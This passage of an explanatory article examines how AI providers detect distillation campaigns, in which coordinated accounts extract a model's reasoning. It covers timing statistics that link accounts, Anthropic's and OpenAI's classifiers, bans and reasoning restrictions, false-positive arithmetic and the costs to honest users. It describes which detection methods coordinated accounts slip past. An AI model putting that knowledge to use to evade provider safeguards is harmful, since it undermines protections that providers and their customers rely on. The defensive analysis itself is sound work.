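Two accounts that are each busy half the time each have a variance of 0.25, so the denominator of *R* is 0.5. If the accounts are independent, the variance of their total is 0.5 and *R* is 1. If they take turns, exactly one is always busy, so the total never varies and *R* is 0. If they are always busy at the same times, *R* is 2. An *R* well below 1 therefore suggests that the accounts share a queue of work. Other statistics look for accounts that take over from each other in a fixed order.

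The method works best when a provider has already identified some of a group's accounts. Given 20% of a group, it ranked the remaining accounts within 20 minutes for several kinds of dispatcher. The chance that a member of the group ranked above an unrelated account was between 92% and 100%, both in a live test with 742 accounts and in the Chutes records. At 92%, the average member would rank below about 240 of 3,000 unrelated accounts, so banning everyone near the top of the list would also ban innocent users.

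Khilar also found two real groups in the Chutes records, of 46 and 56 accounts, that seemed to rotate requests among their accounts. A search of the same records without a starting point did not find the groups that Khilar had added as a test. Some ways of assigning requests leave no timing pattern.

Timing can show that accounts share software, but not why. One test group, representing an ordinary company that spreads its work over ten of its own accounts, looked just like a campaign. An experiment from the October study has the same problem. The provider slows suspicious accounts at random times and watches whether their work moves to others. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams that had backup accounts. The test takes twelve weeks and slows service for everyone in the suspected group.

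### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

Providers have more evidence than these studies allowed themselves, including payment details and network addresses. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) described a set of measures aimed mainly at people trying to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides them into three groups:

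- **Restrictions on reasoning.** Anthropic limits how encrypted reasoning can move between conversations, models and accounts.
- **Classifiers.** A two-stage system looks for requests that try to extract the reasoning and blocks them.
- **Penalties.** Anthropic bans accounts, lowers the usage limits of those that keep trying, and charges for some of the requests it blocks.

Anthropic applied some of the restrictions to new accounts first, because that is where it sees the most abuse. According to its *Preserved thinking*, accounts created since 31 August can't alter the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed it. On the company's two newest models, this rule applies to all accounts. Several models also don't accept reasoning produced under an unrelated account, so a copier can't easily continue on a new account after a ban.

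CNN Chile reports that the charges began on 24 September and apply in areas where Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. The charges make repeated attempts more expensive, except for copiers who pay with stolen card details. Lower limits for suspicious accounts also avoid the main problem with a general limit, because they don't affect the coding agent or the support chatbot.

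OpenAI also investigates groups of accounts that seem to work together. When it finds one account in a network, it bans the linked accounts too, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

### What fell by 90% to 99%

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods cut "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" by a factor of around 10 to 100, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic measured this itself, on its own platform. CNN Chile reports that on some days the amount was too small to measure.

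A fall this large probably reflects a real change, but the 99% figure does not cover all distillation. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and the figure leaves out final answers, summaries and the commands that Claude sends to software tools, all of which can help to train a copy. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that the attackers may have moved to other providers.

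The data left after a hundredfold cut could still be useful. Someone who had been collecting 100,000 reasoning traces a day would still get 1,000, as many as the s1 researchers used to train their model. Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and says it has not yet seen a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences. The figures may worsen once someone makes such an attempt.

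### How many innocent requests a small error rate blocks

Anthropic says the classifier blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests (its false positive rate). The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends largely on how common extraction attempts are, as with wrongly flagged accounts.

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day and its classifier catches 90% of extraction attempts. These numbers are invented because Anthropic has not published the real ones.

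| False positive rate | Extraction attempts | Caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 99,900 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,990 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,990 | 92% |

In the first row, more than half of the blocked requests are legitimate, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of legitimate requests. In the last row, the defence has worked and most copiers have left. The classifier is just as accurate, but more than nine out of ten blocked requests are now legitimate. A provider should therefore be more careful about acting on a single alarm as attacks become rarer.

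The effect of wrongful blocks on a customer depends on how much they use the service. If 0.1% of legitimate requests were blocked at random, someone who sent 860 requests a day would have a 58% chance of at least one wrongful block each day. But wrongful blocks probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as those who often ask a model to explain how it reached an answer. Waiting for several blocked requests before banning an account would protect most casual users, but not these people.

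### Identity checks and shared warnings

An identity check makes each false account more expensive to open, and it works much better alongside fast bans. Suppose a copier needs 3,500 accounts at any time and a check adds $5 to the cost of each. The copier pays an extra $17,500 if the accounts last for the whole campaign. If the provider bans each account after two hours, the copier needs 42,000 accounts a day and pays an extra $210,000 a day. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours, according to CNN Chile.

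Providers have published little about how they check identities. Anthropic tightened verification for educational and research access after the campaigns it disclosed in February, according to C# Corner's *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation Attacks Threatening Model Security*. A sign-up check can't establish who uses an account afterwards, which matters because resellers run many accounts. The think tank CNAS (2026) has studied the supply chains that make adversarial distillation possible.

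Copiers divide their traffic between Anthropic's own API, cloud companies that host Claude, and other developers' models, so each company sees only part of a campaign. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI shares indicators of compromise, traces that help identify an attacker, with other model providers, and C# Corner reports that Anthropic shares them with other AI laboratories.

Companies that share indicators of these attacks need some agreement on what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notes that adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access. An honest customer's queries may match a shared indicator by chance, and a mistake at one company could then lead several to block that customer.

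### What honest users pay

Cross-account monitoring reduces users' privacy even when it flags nobody, because the provider has to analyse everyone's queries together. Khilar warns that the combined statistics can leak information about users, and recommends that a person review each case before the provider acts. Human review should prevent some unfair bans, but it may also lead staff to read the private conversations of people who did nothing wrong. Identity checks create another store of personal data, and some researchers and journalists have good reasons not to give their names.

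Researchers evaluating a model can look like attackers because they send it thousands of varied questions, often from several accounts. Tighter verification may help established institutions, which can prove who they are, more than independent researchers. An evaluator who tests whether a model reveals its reasoning is even more likely to trigger the classifiers, and may have to pay for the blocked requests.

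Some developers had to rewrite software that shortened or edited earlier messages. They can tell Anthropic's API to discard the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that the model may then write far more tokens, which customers pay for. Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers.

Legitimate resellers may have the most to lose. A business that combines many customers' requests and spreads them over several accounts produces the same patterns of content and timing as a proxy network. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so reasoning can still move between them. It does not do this for a reseller whose customers each have their own account, and the reseller may have to identify those customers to show that its business is lawful.
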